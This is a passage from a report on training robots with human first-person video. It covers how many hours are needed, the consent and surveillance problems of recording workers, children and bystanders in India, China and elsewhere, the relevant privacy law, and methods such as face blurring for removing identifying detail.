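Most of that gain came from data about movement. Video alone raised success from 50% to 52.5%. Adding arm positions raised it to 56.3%, and adding finger joints raised it to 65%. This suggests that a developer might keep the hand positions and discard many of the images (see "Reducing what the recordings reveal"). Other model designs benefit more from the images. In *Ego4WAM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on 15,000 hours of video without hand positions, and its average success on the RoboDojo robot benchmark tripled from 3.15% to 9.45%.

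For *HumanNet*, Deng and Zhou (2026) gathered a million hours of video, much of it by automatically finding and downloading clips from the web. Their training experiment used only 1,000 of those hours, so the size of the collection isn't evidence that a robot needs a million. They trained one copy of a vision-language model on 1,000 hours of human video and another on 100 hours of robot recordings, then trained both on the same 34 hours of robot data. The copy trained on human video reached about the same validation loss as the other, and a slightly lower loss on several of the five groups of test tasks. No robot attempted a task in this comparison, but if loss predicts performance here as it did in EgoScale, ten hours of human video were worth about one hour of robot data.

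*HumanScale* (2026) found human video more valuable than that. Training on it led to a lower loss than training on the same number of hours of robot data. People paused less than the teleoperated robots did and handled a wider range of objects in more varied scenes. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a project called Dyna-2 that trained on a million hours and reported continuing improvement.

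### Half an hour for one task

In *HumanEgo*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to put a croissant on a plate using only video from a person's camera glasses. The robot succeeded in 50% of trials with about 7 minutes of video and 95% with 30 minutes. Each demonstration took around 40 seconds, so the 30-minute recording contained about 45. The team also trained the robot to restack cups, water flowers and turn a crank. Across all four tasks, it succeeded in 75% of trials with 15 minutes of video per task and 92.5% with 30 minutes.

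The method leaves the robot much less to learn from the video. Software erases the person's arm from each image, draws a gripper in its place and calculates the position of each hand relative to each object. In the flower-watering task, adding these positions to the plain images raised success from 7.5% to 85%. Other people had already trained the software that finds the objects and tracks the hands, so the 30 minutes include only the new recording. Results also depend heavily on the method. EgoZero, the camera-glasses system mentioned earlier, did well in its own tests but was among the weakest of the competing methods that Wang and colleagues trained on the same recordings.

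The finished policies worked well with new backgrounds, lighting and camera angles, and with unfamiliar objects of the same kind, succeeding in 85–91% of trials on two of the tasks. But the tasks stayed the same, and they suited a simple two-fingered gripper. The method's precision levels off at about 1 cm, and it assumes that an object does not slip once grasped, so it would not be suitable for the syringe.

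### What the extra hours are for

These results are compatible because HumanEgo needed to learn one known task at a time, while the large collections prepare a model for many tasks and places. Ma, Li and colleagues found both patterns in a single experiment. They pretrained models on between 100 and 50,000 hours of human video, then gave each model the same 50 robot demonstrations of each of 50 simulated tasks. The success rates depended heavily on how far the test differed from those demonstrations:

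| Test scene | No human video | 100 hours | 5,000 hours | 50,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the demonstrations | 88% | 87–89% | 87–89% | 87–89% |
| New background and table surface | 29% | 49% | 62% | 73% |
| New background, clutter, lighting and table height | 8% | 22% | 32% | 43% |

Using 50,000 hours of human video made a large difference in the changed scenes but almost none in the familiar scene. Each doubling between 5,000 and 50,000 hours still added about three points in the changed scenes. A weaker version of the model improved from 71% to 80% in the familiar scene as the amount of human video rose from 100 to 10,000 hours, but its gains in the changed scenes were again much larger.

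A robot that does six simple chores in one household might therefore need only three hours of video, at half an hour per chore. At the same rate, the 6,015 tasks in EgoScale would need about 3,000 hours. That figure is crude because it assumes that every task is as easy as serving a croissant. Training this way would also produce thousands of separate policies, none of which could do a task that nobody had recorded. The case for collecting tens of thousands of hours depends on wanting a robot that can do unrecorded tasks.

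### Variety against volume

If extra hours help mainly with unfamiliar places and tasks, a developer might get the same benefit from fewer but more varied hours. The evidence on this is mixed.

Ma, Li and colleagues compared two ways of shrinking the same 5,000-hour collection. The first kept all 2,288 tasks and 2,953 scenes but used fewer recordings of each. The second also dropped tasks and scenes, so that 100 hours covered only 62 tasks and 222 scenes. Success rose more steeply with added hours under the second method, and because both series end with the same 5,000 hours, the steeper one must start lower. The slopes imply that when the background was new, the success rate at 100 hours was roughly 8 percentage points higher if all the tasks and scenes were kept.

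Adding rare tasks can be a poor use of recording time. Sun and colleagues started with 1,000 hours of the 500 most common tasks in their data, then added either more hours of those tasks or rarer tasks. With 4,000 hours of the common tasks, the score on RoboDojo's generalisation tests rose from 5.0 to 7.8. With 12,000 hours spread over 6,000 tasks, it rose only to 7.0, and performance on precise work got worse. Performance on long tasks improved equally either way, despite the threefold difference in recording time. All these scores are low, so small differences are hard to interpret.

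*Ego Guidance* (2026) found that success under changed conditions kept rising up to 1,500 hours, the largest amount tested. But it found no consistent gain from increasing the variety of scenes, objects or interactions while keeping the number of clips fixed.

A model may need enough examples of each common task before it benefits from rarer ones, which would explain all three results. If so, a developer training a kitchen robot would do better to record the same twenty chores in many kitchens than to record hundreds of unusual chores once or twice. The studies used different models and tests, though, so the developer should check this on their own robot.

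### From hours to people

The number of people needed to record a given amount of video varies widely. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes 10,124 hours from 12,227 contributors, about 50 minutes each, and most of them recorded at work. ("Recording people at work and at home" covers how companies obtain such footage.) At that rate, going from 20,000 to 40,000 hours would take about 24,000 more contributors. Ten people wearing cameras for a full working year could record roughly the same 20,000 additional hours, but the recordings would cover far fewer places and reveal much more about each person. Both estimates leave out bystanders who appear in the recordings.

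Developers may also have to record more than they use. Ma, Li and colleagues started with 104,289 hours of existing video and kept 50,000. Their filters removed footage where the hands were out of view, the motion tracking jumped or nothing happened for a long time. Some sources lost more than half their hours while another lost only 2%, so careful recording can reduce the number of people needed.

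### When to stop recording

A developer can decide in stages, starting with existing video, such as the 50,000 hours that Ma, Li and colleagues released.

1. **Choose the test first.** Use the robot's own tasks in homes that appear nowhere in the training data, decide how large an improvement would matter, and run enough trials to detect it. Eighty trials per model can't reliably reveal a gain of 5 points, but a simulated test with 2,500 can. Validation loss is cheaper to measure and is a reasonable substitute once the developer has checked that it predicts success on this robot.
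2. **Train on nested subsets.** Use 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the video, with each subset containing the smaller ones. Keep the robot data the same throughout. Compare each model at its best point, because models with little video start to get worse if training continues for too long. Choose the subsets by household or workplace, not by clip, since the decision is whether to record in more of them.
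3. **Plot the gain per doubling.** This is the difference between two scores divided by log₂(new hours / old hours). Hours on an ordinary scale make the curve look flat early on, while a logarithmic scale can hide how much recording the next step requires.
4. **Test variety against volume.** Train two models on the same number of hours and the same chores, one with video from a few homes and one with video from many. If the second does better, shorter sessions in more homes will help, though this means recording more people for less time each.
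5. **Compare the next doubling with the people it would record.** Convert the extra hours into contributors and likely bystanders. Stop if the expected gain does not justify recording them, or if there is a less intrusive way to get it.

Results from the Chinese retailer JD's robotics team, in *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), show how this works. The team used about 10%, 25% and 100% of a 53,000-hour collection to train the part of its system that predicts how a scene will change. It left the robot data unchanged and scored the robot out of 100:

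| Hours of human video | Familiar tasks | Gain per doubling | Unfamiliar variations | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5,300 | 83.1 | – | 56.9 | – |
| About 13,000 | 89.4 | 4.8 | 67.7 | 8.2 |
| About 53,000 | 97.5 | 4.1 | 72.4 | 2.4 |

Both scores were still rising, and the team saw no sign of a plateau, but the gain per doubling on unfamiliar variations had fallen from about 8 points to about 2. On familiar tasks, more recording could add at most 2.5 points, because the score can't exceed 100. The next doubling would take another 53,000 hours, or about 64,000 contributors at the rate in *HubEgo-100K*. The test used only three amounts of video and a modest number of trials, so the estimate of 2 points could easily be wrong, and the developer should repeat the test before relying on it. If the result is similar, recording tens of thousands more people for such a small improvement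 would be hard to justify.

The developer should also look at which failures remain. If a robot fails because the recordings omit a common cause, such as the heat under a pot, more hours of the same footage will not help. If it fails on particular objects, a few recordings of those objects may be enough. In one test by Sun and colleagues, a robot put familiar objects into a basket 60% of the time, but new ones only 10% of the time. After the researchers added 100 demonstrations by people handling new objects, the robot's success rate with them rose to 60%.

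## Recording people at work and at home

After estimating how many hours of video a robot needs, a developer has to decide whom to record. Footage of somebody chopping onions may be equally useful to the robot whether the cook took a job in a studio or wore a camera because a supervisor said so, but the difference is large for the cook. People tend to find it hardest to refuse in the settings that supply the most footage for the least money.

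### Six sources of video

| Source | Who appears | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Staged sets | Paid staff | The staff, by turning down the job; there are few or no bystanders |
| Paid volunteers at home | The volunteer, family and visitors | The volunteer and other adults in the home, but not a small child |
| Employees at work | The wearer, co-workers and sometimes customers | Only workers who can say no without angering a supervisor |
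| Customers' smart glasses | Everyone the owner looks at | The owner, through the settings; others only if they notice the camera |
| Cars and home appliances | The owner, household, passengers and passers-by | Mainly the owner, through the settings or by not buying the product |
| Public web video | Anyone in an uploaded clip | The uploader, by removing the clip before somebody copies it |

In most rows, the person who owns the camera or signed the contract has the most control. With smart glasses, that person is usually the wearer. Gizchina's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have a SERIOUS Privacy Problem You Should Know About* (2026) describes a Guardian investigation that found human contractors can review some of the images wearers send to Meta's AI assistant. The wearer can stop sending images, but a friend across the table has only a small light to show that the glasses are recording, and the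 digital-rights group EFF points out that cheap modifications can disable it.

Cars and appliances that record groups raise the same problem of consent. When Uber was planning to record rides, Fortune (2019) asked how a passenger travelling with friends could get everyone's permission. Employees of Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, were reported that same year to be using customers' clips to train its software. In 2023, a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission over this practice required Ring to delete the models and algorithms it had derived from unlawfully reviewed videos. A company that trains on footage without permission can therefore lose the trained model as well as the footage.

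The million-hour HumanNet collection relied heavily on web video. This requires no new filming, but the people in the videos may not have agreed to this use. Somebody who uploaded a cooking lesson in 2015 was offering it to viewers, and the relatives in the background may not know the clip exists.

### A factory and a mock home in Karur

NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes three men handing out GoPro cameras and smart glasses at the Texworth textile factory in Karur, in southern India. It was the third time that Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons there, had been told to wear one. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said. She learned from the reporter that the recordings of her hands were meant to help robots take over jobs like hers.

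Kirubakaran has worked there for ten years, six days a week from about nine to six, and earns $90 a month. That is less than 40 cents an hour at the factory, and it is her ordinary wage, not a fee for the recording. She could see the camera, but nobody had told her that she was helping to train a possible replacement, so she could not decide whether to do it. Even if she had known, refusing would have been difficult, because she helps to support her family on this wage and says it is the only job she knows.

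Elsewhere in Karur, the data company Objectways has fitted out a floor of its offices as a three-bedroom house. A woman records herself chopping onions in the mock kitchen. In another room, young men with cameras on their heads use hand-held robot claws to screw bottle lids on and off about 100 times, using dozens of kinds of bottle. These people know what the camera is for because recording is their job, and no customers or children pass through the rooms.

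The mock house is limited because it is only one house. Many Indian families eat from steel plates, and an Objectways employee explained that a robot trained to grip steel could smash the ceramic plates common in American homes. The company therefore also pays Americans to film their own housework. The tests on human video described earlier showed that more footage helps most when the robot is in unfamiliar surroundings, and footage from a single set has little variety.

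Recording in rented homes is a compromise. *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava, 2026) describes jobs advertised by the staffing company Instawork at a location it calls "Airbnb / Kitchen Setup". Staff perform scripted chores there for 25,000 rupees a month, with a trainer and a supervisor. Recording in a dozen rented kitchens would capture a dozen different sinks and stoves without exposing anybody's family. But a private flat becomes a workplace, and the trade unionist Clifton Rosario asks who would be responsible if somebody were harassed there.

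### Memories.ai and a million hours in a month

Memories.ai, a San Francisco company started by two former Meta researchers, pays people around the world to carry out recording tasks with a camera that weighs less than 45 grams and is mounted on the head, chest or wrist. According to *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026), the company says that its network recorded more than a million hours in the platform's first month of testing and that it wants more than ten million by March 2027. It also says that three of the top five AI laboratories buy its data, but it will not name them.

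A million hours is nearly fifty times the collection used in EgoScale. The number of people behind it depends on how long each one records:

| Recording time per person in the month | People needed for a million hours |
|---|---|
| 160 hours (a full-time job) | 6,250 |
| 43 hours (10 hours a week) | About 23,000 |
| 50 minutes (the HubEgo-100K average) | 1.2 million |

The middle row uses the weekly minimum that Micro1, another data company, sets for people who record at home, according to KQ2. Collecting another nine million hours by the end of March would take nearly two million hours a month, or about 12,000 people recording full-time. These figures don't count the co-workers and passers-by who Shao says can also be recorded.

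Memories.ai's *Privacy Policy* (2026), dated six months before the recording platform launched, covers people who visit the website, open an account or contact the company, but does not mention people who appear in somebody else's video. The company promises to delete information on request, with exceptions that the law allows, and may otherwise keep it for as long as the company's purposes require. Contributors may sign a separate agreement with stricter terms, but strangers in the background of a video do not sign any agreement.

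The footage is also easy to search. In *Capture the world as humans experience it*, the company advertises automatic tagging of "objects, actions, scenes, and people", and gives the example of searching for every time someone corrected a mistake. The same search could help a robotics laboratory find examples of people recovering from errors, or help an employer identify who makes the most errors. The company's website also offers security customers a way to recognise the same person across several cameras. Any promise about what the footage will be used for therefore needs to be in the contract, although the website does not show that the company applies this technology to contributors' footage.

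### China's collection programmes

The Chinese retailer JD.com has the largest announced programme, which aims to record ten million hours in two years. Rest of World reports that the company is working with the local government of Suqian, where residents of a "data collection neighborhood" earn money by filming their chores. JD.com eventually wants 100,000 employees and 500,000 other people to take part. Split equally, the target is about 17 hours per person, so the company would learn a little about a very large number of people and homes.

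Gao Bo, a stay-at-home mother in Shandong province, films her housework for six hours a day at 20 yuan (about $3) an hour. She says nobody had paid her to cook or do laundry before. The work lets her stay at home with her teenage son, but it also means a camera runs in the home where he lives.

The Suqian programme has also recruited workers at a home for elderly people. Head cameras recording carers' hands there would often also record the residents they are touching, who may be undressed, confused or unable to leave the room. Micro1 has said that robot developers will also need data from nursing homes and hospitals. It would be much better to start by recording actors in a mock ward.

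Two data suppliers in Guangdong told Rest of World that they were working with dozens of electronics and packaging factories, where workers wear head cameras and wrist sensors. Some factory owners hesitate because the equipment may slow the work. One supplier tries to persuade them by telling them that trained robots will eventually work in their factories, but that argument is unlikely to appeal to the workers being recorded.

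Some customers pay to be recorded. Daniel Wang, who lives in Beijing, paid 149 yuan for a three-hour visit from a humanoid robot and a human housekeeper. The robot took an hour to fold about three pieces of clothing, and the housekeeper did most of the chores. The robot's main job was to collect data, and Wang said he was comfortable with that. He knew what was happening, had invited the robot in and could send it away.

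China also had at least 30 staged data-collection facilities in major cities by the end of 2025, according to The Standard. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026) describes one company where hundreds of young workers spend their days in virtual-reality headsets and exoskeletons. The work sounds tedious, but it involves few people who have not agreed to it.

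### When recording becomes surveillance

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* helps to explain why Wang's visit seems acceptable and Kirubakaran's camera does not. Nissenbaum set it out in a 2004 article and developed it in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). On this view, privacy requires information to flow according to the norms of the setting it came from, not to stay secret. A patient can tell a doctor about a rash without losing privacy, but the doctor would violate the norms of medicine by selling that information to an advertiser.

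The theory describes each flow of information with five elements: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. Changing any one can break a norm. A new flow that breaks a norm is suspect, but it may still be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old practice. A camera that detects falls might be justified in a care home because it protects the residents, but selling its video to a robot maker does nothing for them.

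A separate test determines whether a recording counts as surveillance in the sense given at the start. Sending a single clip to the wrong person breaks a norm, but it is surveillance only if it is part of a routine that people cannot readily discover or refuse. Three people who often appear in robot-training video show how the tests work together.

Coworkers who appear in the footage expect colleagues to see and overhear what happens on the factory floor, and they expect most of it to be forgotten. Early in 2026, workers at two garment factories near Delhi wore cameras from Egolab.AI. Managers gave them various explanations, such as showing clients the quality of the work or training future staff. Some of the workers opened the cameras, put the memory cards in their phones and found that the cameras were also recording their voices, according to an openDemocracy investigation republished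 by The Wire. Egolab's sales material offered factory owners free efficiency reports from the same footage. A sample report attributed 51% of idle time to "socialising" and noted that workers from other stations had gathered near the person wearing camera 2.

The people who gathered around camera 2 were not even wearing it. Information that colleagues had picked up by casual observation now went to the employer and an outside company for measurement. Recording workers without explanation and over their objections is surveillance, even if its main purpose is to train a robot. Recording could be acceptable if it captured only the wearer's hands, without sound, and if nearby colleagues were first told about it and given somewhere else to work.

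A *child at home* behaves as people do among family, and parents normally decide what outsiders may see. A parent whom a company pays by the hour has a financial interest in that decision. One recruitment advertisement on SimplyHired asks people to film in their own home or in one "where every adult occupant consents", a condition that does not cover children. A parent's signature may satisfy the law, but a four-year-old cannot understand that strangers will watch video of the kitchen, and may object to it at fourteen. The parent can almost always wait to film chores until the child is at school.

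A camera worn by a shopkeeper can record customers' faces, their groceries and perhaps their card numbers. Kava describes Nagraj, a grocer in Bengaluru who wears an iPhone on a headband while customers pass money across the counter. A shopkeeper who served twenty people an hour would handle 3,200 purchases in a 160-hour month. Customers may expect a security camera, but few would guess that a robotics company receives the video. The lawyer Gene Kang told Fortune (2026) that someone who notices a phone pointed at their face and doesn't object could arguably have given implied consent, but that inconspicuous glasses undermine this argument. An iPhone on a forehead is easier to see, but customers still can't tell from it where the video goes.

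In *A Gig Surveillance Economy*, the law professor Elizabeth Joh defines *gig surveillance work* as short-term freelance surveillance that generates data for later sale. Nagraj's work fits this definition. He is paid for recording, while the customers supply much of the private information. Filming Nagraj as he stocks the shelves before opening would teach a robot most of the same hand movements without recording the customers.

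Contextual integrity is weaker here because people disagree about the norms of a crowded market or an open-plan factory, and those norms can shift as cameras become common. A developer who waits long enough could claim that everyone now expects to be filmed. It is better to ask the people in the setting than to guess what they expect. The Delhi workers made their answer clear by repeatedly taking the cameras off, and the factories ended the recording after two weeks.

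### The law in late 2026

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers video in which a person is identifiable. It can apply to footage from Karur if a company uses it as part of the activities of an EU office. Filming the kitchen for a family album is exempt, but filming it for a data company almost certainly isn't.

Under the GDPR, a company needs a lawful basis for using the video. Of the six the regulation lists, consent and legitimate interests are the most likely to fit. Consent has to be free, specific and informed. To rely on legitimate interests, the company must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the rights and interests of the people in the video do not outweigh it. Those people can object at any time. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed wording that would confirm the use of legitimate interests for developing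 AI, still subject to a balancing test. A developer who intends to rely on that wording would need to check whether it has become law.

A lawful basis for collecting data does not cover every later use. Under the rule of *purpose limitation*, a company must specify why it is collecting data and may not later use them in ways incompatible with that purpose. Egolab's efficiency reports would need their own justification in the EU, because measuring how long people chat is a different purpose from teaching a robot to sew. A shop that wants to sell its old security video for robot training would also need a separate justification.

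People also have a right to know that they are being recorded. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that body cameras worn by ticket inspectors in Stockholm collect data directly from passengers, so the transport company must inform passengers at the time of recording. The company can put the essentials on a sign and the rest somewhere easy to find. A robotics company that puts cameras on shop assistants' heads would probably have the same duty to customers.

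Employees' consent is weak because the employer controls their pay and prospects. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in its 2020 guidelines that employees are unlikely to be able to refuse freely. The guidelines do allow exceptions, including one that resembles robot training. If a film crew wants to work in part of an office, the employer can ask the people who sit there for consent. That consent can be valid because anyone who declines gets an equivalent desk elsewhere during filming and suffers no penalty. A factory could offer workers who decline a similar workstation outside the camera's view, at the same pay. Some national laws go further. In Germany, a works council, where there is one, has a say before an employer introduces equipment that can monitor staff.

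The GDPR places extra restrictions on biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. These probably don't cover finger positions used only to train a gripper, but they would cover matching faces between clips. In the US, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers scans of "hand or face geometry" and requires written notice, a written release and a public schedule for deletion. It also forbids companies to sell or otherwise profit from such data, even with consent. It is unclear whether software that tracks finger joints produces a scan of hand geometry, so a company that sells hand-position data recorded in Illinois takes a legal risk. Unlike the GDPR, the Illinois law lets an employer make signing the release a condition of the job.

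India passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, but The Wire reports that most of its privacy provisions, including those on consent, do not take effect until mid-2027. Consent will then have to be free, specific and informed. Companies will have to make the request for consent available in India's major languages and get verifiable consent from a parent for anyone under 18. The Act will also let employers use some data without consent "for the purposes of employment", but it would be hard to justify selling video of an employee's hands to a foreign robot company on those grounds.

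Employers might instead write the cameras into contracts. Saruparia and Kachhawaha (2026) argue in *Why Employment Surveillance Clauses Are Void, Not Just Risky, Under DPDP Regime* that the new law voids similar clauses on tracking emails and keystrokes. Courts have not yet tested this argument for head cameras. Rosario also relies on the constitution, arguing that people cannot waive fundamental rights and that India's Supreme Court has recognised poverty as a form of compulsion. Until the new rules apply, a buyer of Indian footage cannot assume that people agreed freely to be recorded just because the footage was collected legally.

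### What developers say in their defence

The best argument for paid recording is that many people want the work. Gao earns money from housework she would otherwise do unpaid, and can stop when she likes. In the US, TaskVerse offers $14 for each hour of video it approves, so about six and a half approved hours pay as much as Kirubakaran earns in a month. Refusing to buy the footage would remove some of these jobs and might not protect anyone.

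Developers also argue that many of the robots will do work that people avoid. Ravi Shankar, chief executive of Objectways, told NPR that the company's Indian clients want help tapping rubber trees, dusting remote solar panels and removing stems from chillies, a physically gruelling job. Shankar expects robots to remain more expensive than workers in India. Manish Agarwal of Humyn Labs, another Indian data company, told AFP in a report carried by Dawn that networks of people and robots will work together.

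These arguments are reasonable for the people and jobs they describe, but they do not cover Kirubakaran, who was not offered a choice and whose job is already filled. They partly apply to Sushmitha, a tailor in the same market as Nagraj. Instawork's representatives told her that the robot might one day do her work, and she agreed to record. "Doesn't feel okay," she told Kava, but the money was useful. Her decision was informed, which is better than what happened in Karur, but that does not settle whether she was paid fairly.

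The pay can be less than it appears. Sushmitha and her neighbours began at 300 rupees an hour but soon received 200, and they had no written agreement to appeal to. In an investigation of the trade in China for the technology magazine Huxiu, *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("For 10 yuan an hour, she sold herself to the robots"), 易 (2026) describes a seamstress who gets 10 yuan an hour on top of her wages, while data from portable cameras sell for 100 to 300 yuan an hour. Part of the difference covers the seller's spending on equipment, video processing and rejected clips.

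Yi also tried a recording platform that advertised up to 45 yuan an hour, but the basic rate was 20 yuan per approved hour and the rest depended on daily bonuses. Half an hour of wiping tables and similar chores earned less than 10 yuan because the platform rejected part of the video. Renting the camera cost 19 yuan a day during a promotion and about 39 yuan otherwise, so at the basic rate a contributor would work one or two hours a day to cover the rental.

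### A procedure for collecting video

A developer who wants the same twenty chores recorded in many kitchens could proceed as follows.

1. Start with the source that exposes the fewest people. Use a mock kitchen for basic movements, then rented homes, then volunteers' homes. Go into workplaces only if a test shows that the robot fails without recordings from them, and leave out bedrooms, hospital wards and care homes unless the robot is meant to help there.
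2. Explain the purpose before anyone puts on a camera. Contributors should know who will receive the video, how long each company will keep it and whether the robot may do their kind of work. Give them this in writing, in a language they read, with time to ask questions. In shared places, put a short notice at each entrance and use a visible recording light. Erin Relford, a privacy engineer at Google, recommends both for robots in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, along with contact details for questions.
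3. Make refusal easy to use. In a workplace, let an outside person collect the answers so that supervisors do not learn who declined. Offer the same shift, pay and type of work without a camera. Check how many people refuse and how many stop later. If all 500 workers in a factory agree on the first morning, it is more likely that they felt unable to refuse than that all of them wanted to wear cameras.
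4. Keep bystanders out of the recording. Film the shop before it opens and the kitchen when the children are out. Turn off the microphone unless narration is necessary, since some places, such as California, require everyone in a private conversation to agree to its recording. Give the wearer a pause button, pay for the paused minutes, and delete clips showing anyone who has not agreed. Blurring can catch some mistakes (see "Reducing what the recordings reveal"), but a bystander should not have to depend on it.
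5. Pay for the time people spend, including clips that fail inspection for reasons outside their control. Put the rate in writing, supply the equipment free and pay employees extra on top of their normal wage. At $14 an hour, even 20,000 hours cost $280,000 in contributors' pay. A developer who cannot afford a fair rate should collect fewer hours.
6. Set a deletion date for each kind of data. Rejected clips are easy to forget because nobody has paid for them, but they may show just as much of somebody's home, so delete them as soon as the contributor has had a chance to dispute the rejection. Delete raw video once the hand positions or other useful measurements have been extracted and checked, unless there is a specific reason to keep it.
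7. Restrict resale. Contracts should forbid buyers to identify people, rate workers' productivity or sell the footage on without the same conditions. This is harder when there are several companies in the chain. Dawn describes an Objectways subcontractor with 2,000 contributors that supplies about a dozen larger data firms. If one contributor asks for deletion, the request may have to reach all of them and every developer who bought from them, so keep a list of who received each clip.
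8. Say what withdrawal can achieve after training. Deleting a video does not remove its influence from a finished model. Removing that influence reliably usually means training again without the video, and faster methods of "unlearning" are hard to verify. Hold new footage for, say, 30 days before using it, so that people who change their minds can withdraw completely. After that, delete the footage and measurements, leave them out of future training, and tell the contributor which existing models will still have learned from them.

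The last step depends on people knowing that they can withdraw. Instawork told Kava that contributors can leave the programme and ask for deletion, but none of the workers Kava interviewed had heard of this. Before buying footage, a developer can phone a few randomly chosen contributors and ask what they agreed to and how they would get their video deleted. An impact assessment (see "Approving and checking a whole programme") should include their answers.

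## Reducing what the recordings reveal

People who agree to film their cooking have not necessarily agreed to reveal their prescriptions, their visitors' faces or the layout of their home. Developers can remove some of this information at each stage between the camera and the finished model. Removing it early is usually safer, because fewer people and computers hold it. But no method removes all of it, and some methods leave a lot of it in place.

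### Capturing less

The simplest protection is to switch the camera off when nothing useful is happening. For *RoboCap-10k* (2026), Hughes, Ali and colleagues collected 10,000 hours of video from employees who wore a hat with six cameras during their shifts. Annotators cut out idle time and walks between workstations, which left clips with a median length of about 18 seconds. If a switch had started recording with each task, much of the discarded footage would never have been recorded, and nobody would have had to view it to remove it. The hats recorded no sound, so the collection can't reveal a conversation or identify anyone by voice, but it also lacks spoken explanations, such as a cook's remark about the heat.

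Using a different sensor can remove more information. A depth sensor records how far away each surface is but not its colour, so it doesn't capture the print on a letter. It still records the shape of the room and how people move. A robot using only depth can't tell mustard from mayonnaise if the jars are the same shape. A low-resolution camera keeps the colours but loses small details.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured how coarser images affected a simulated robot's ability to follow written directions through buildings. They pixelated its camera view to varying degrees, replacing blocks of pixels with flat colour. Their efficiency score gives a successful trip full credit only if the robot took the shortest route.

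| Pixelation strength | Success in familiar buildings | Efficiency | Success in new buildings | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary image) | 66% | 0.60 | 51% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 63% | 0.54 | 59% | 0.50 |
| 8 | 46% | 0.34 | 36% | 0.27 |
| 16 | 40% | 0.26 | 38% | 0.26 |
| 32 | 39% | 0.26 | 34% | 0.24 |

Mild pixelation reduced performance only slightly, but performance dropped sharply between strengths 4 and 8. At strength 8 the robot often still reached its goal, but by longer routes. Performance appeared to improve at strength 4 in new buildings, which suggests that the figures are noisy. The experiment didn't measure how recognisable a face or a document was at each strength, so a developer can't tell from it which setting is the best compromise between privacy and performance.

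The test was part of SPINE, a proposed framework that adjusts a robot's sensing to how private its surroundings are. In a park, the robot uses its full camera image and may send it to remote computers. In an office corridor, it masks faces before analysing the image. In a private office, it processes data locally, hides irrelevant details and avoids sensitive areas. In a bedroom or bathroom, it may have to turn the camera off, rely on a laser scanner and erase its memory afterwards. If two levels of protection could apply, the robot uses the stricter one.

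Fan and colleagues tried these rules on a small wheeled robot in a mock home four metres square. The robot drove to the kitchen normally, had to pixelate its view or tilt its camera down before entering the study, and could not enter the bedroom. Yet SPINE lists detecting falls in bedrooms as a use, and a robot that stays outside can't do that. The framework also treats a park as outside the GDPR, but the regulation covers identifiable people in public places too, so a developer should not copy that rule.

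### Blurring faces and text

Software has to find a face before it can blur it. This is difficult with a head-mounted camera, which often shows people from above, at the distorted edge of the image or behind a tool. A standard face detector found only 25% of faces in RoboCap footage. Hughes and colleagues trained their own detector on about 1,000 hours of labelled video, and it found 77% at the setting they used for the released collection. A looser setting found 88% but produced four times as many false alarms, each of which could blur the hands that a robot is supposed to learn from.

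The software then follows each face between frames and fills the gaps, so fewer than the remaining 23% should be visible in the released video, but a face that the detector never finds will stay visible. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (2026) reports a similar problem in driving footage, where Meta's EgoBlur tool, at its default setting, misses many of the things it should blur.

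The second step can fail too. The usual method, *Gaussian blur*, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, which spreads the details out but keeps much of the information. In *Privacy Blur*, Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) reversed it by searching for a sharp image that would produce the same blurred one. The reversal raised character-recognition software's accuracy from 35% to 88% on lightly blurred number plates, and from 26% to 60% on more strongly blurred ones. On plates reduced to a 4 × 4 grid of flat blocks, accuracy stayed at about 25%, close to the 22% scored when the whole plate was one colour.

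This attack requires knowing the blurring software and its settings, which dataset publishers sometimes release. Hughes and colleagues call their Gaussian blur irreversible because they re-encode the video and do not distribute the originals. Withholding the originals doesn't prevent an attack that works from the blurred copy, although re-encoding may make it harder. Covering each face with a flat colour is safer and reduces model performance very little. In tests by Mahloujifar and colleagues, an image classifier scored 75.9% after training on ordinary photographs, 75.0% with Gaussian blur and 75.4% with each face replaced by its average colour. Software that estimates body pose lost more, about two points from 63.5.

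Robots may not need to see people's faces for many jobs. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *HABIT*, trained a robot to work alongside a person on six tasks, such as sorting waste and packing boxes. It succeeded in 91 of 120 trials when trained on the original video and 95 of 120 when trained on video with blurred faces. The difference could easily be luck. The robot could still see the person's arms and posture, which indicated when to wait or move aside. Other systems may be more sensitive to blurring. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (2026) summarises earlier research in which smaller models and those using high-resolution images lost more accuracy from anonymisation, so each developer should run this comparison on their own robot.

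Text in recordings needs its own detector, because a medicine label or an open email can identify a household without showing anyone's face. RoboCap's anonymisation step covers only faces, although about 340 hours of its footage show digital and other workplace tasks in which a screen might be visible.

Blurring also leaves clothing and body shape visible. *Generative Video Anonymization* (2026) tests methods that replace the whole body with a generated one. The test video came from camera glasses worn in a Vienna museum, and some methods also changed people in the paintings. In kitchen video, a similar error could put a generated hand in the wrong place and teach a robot a movement nobody made.

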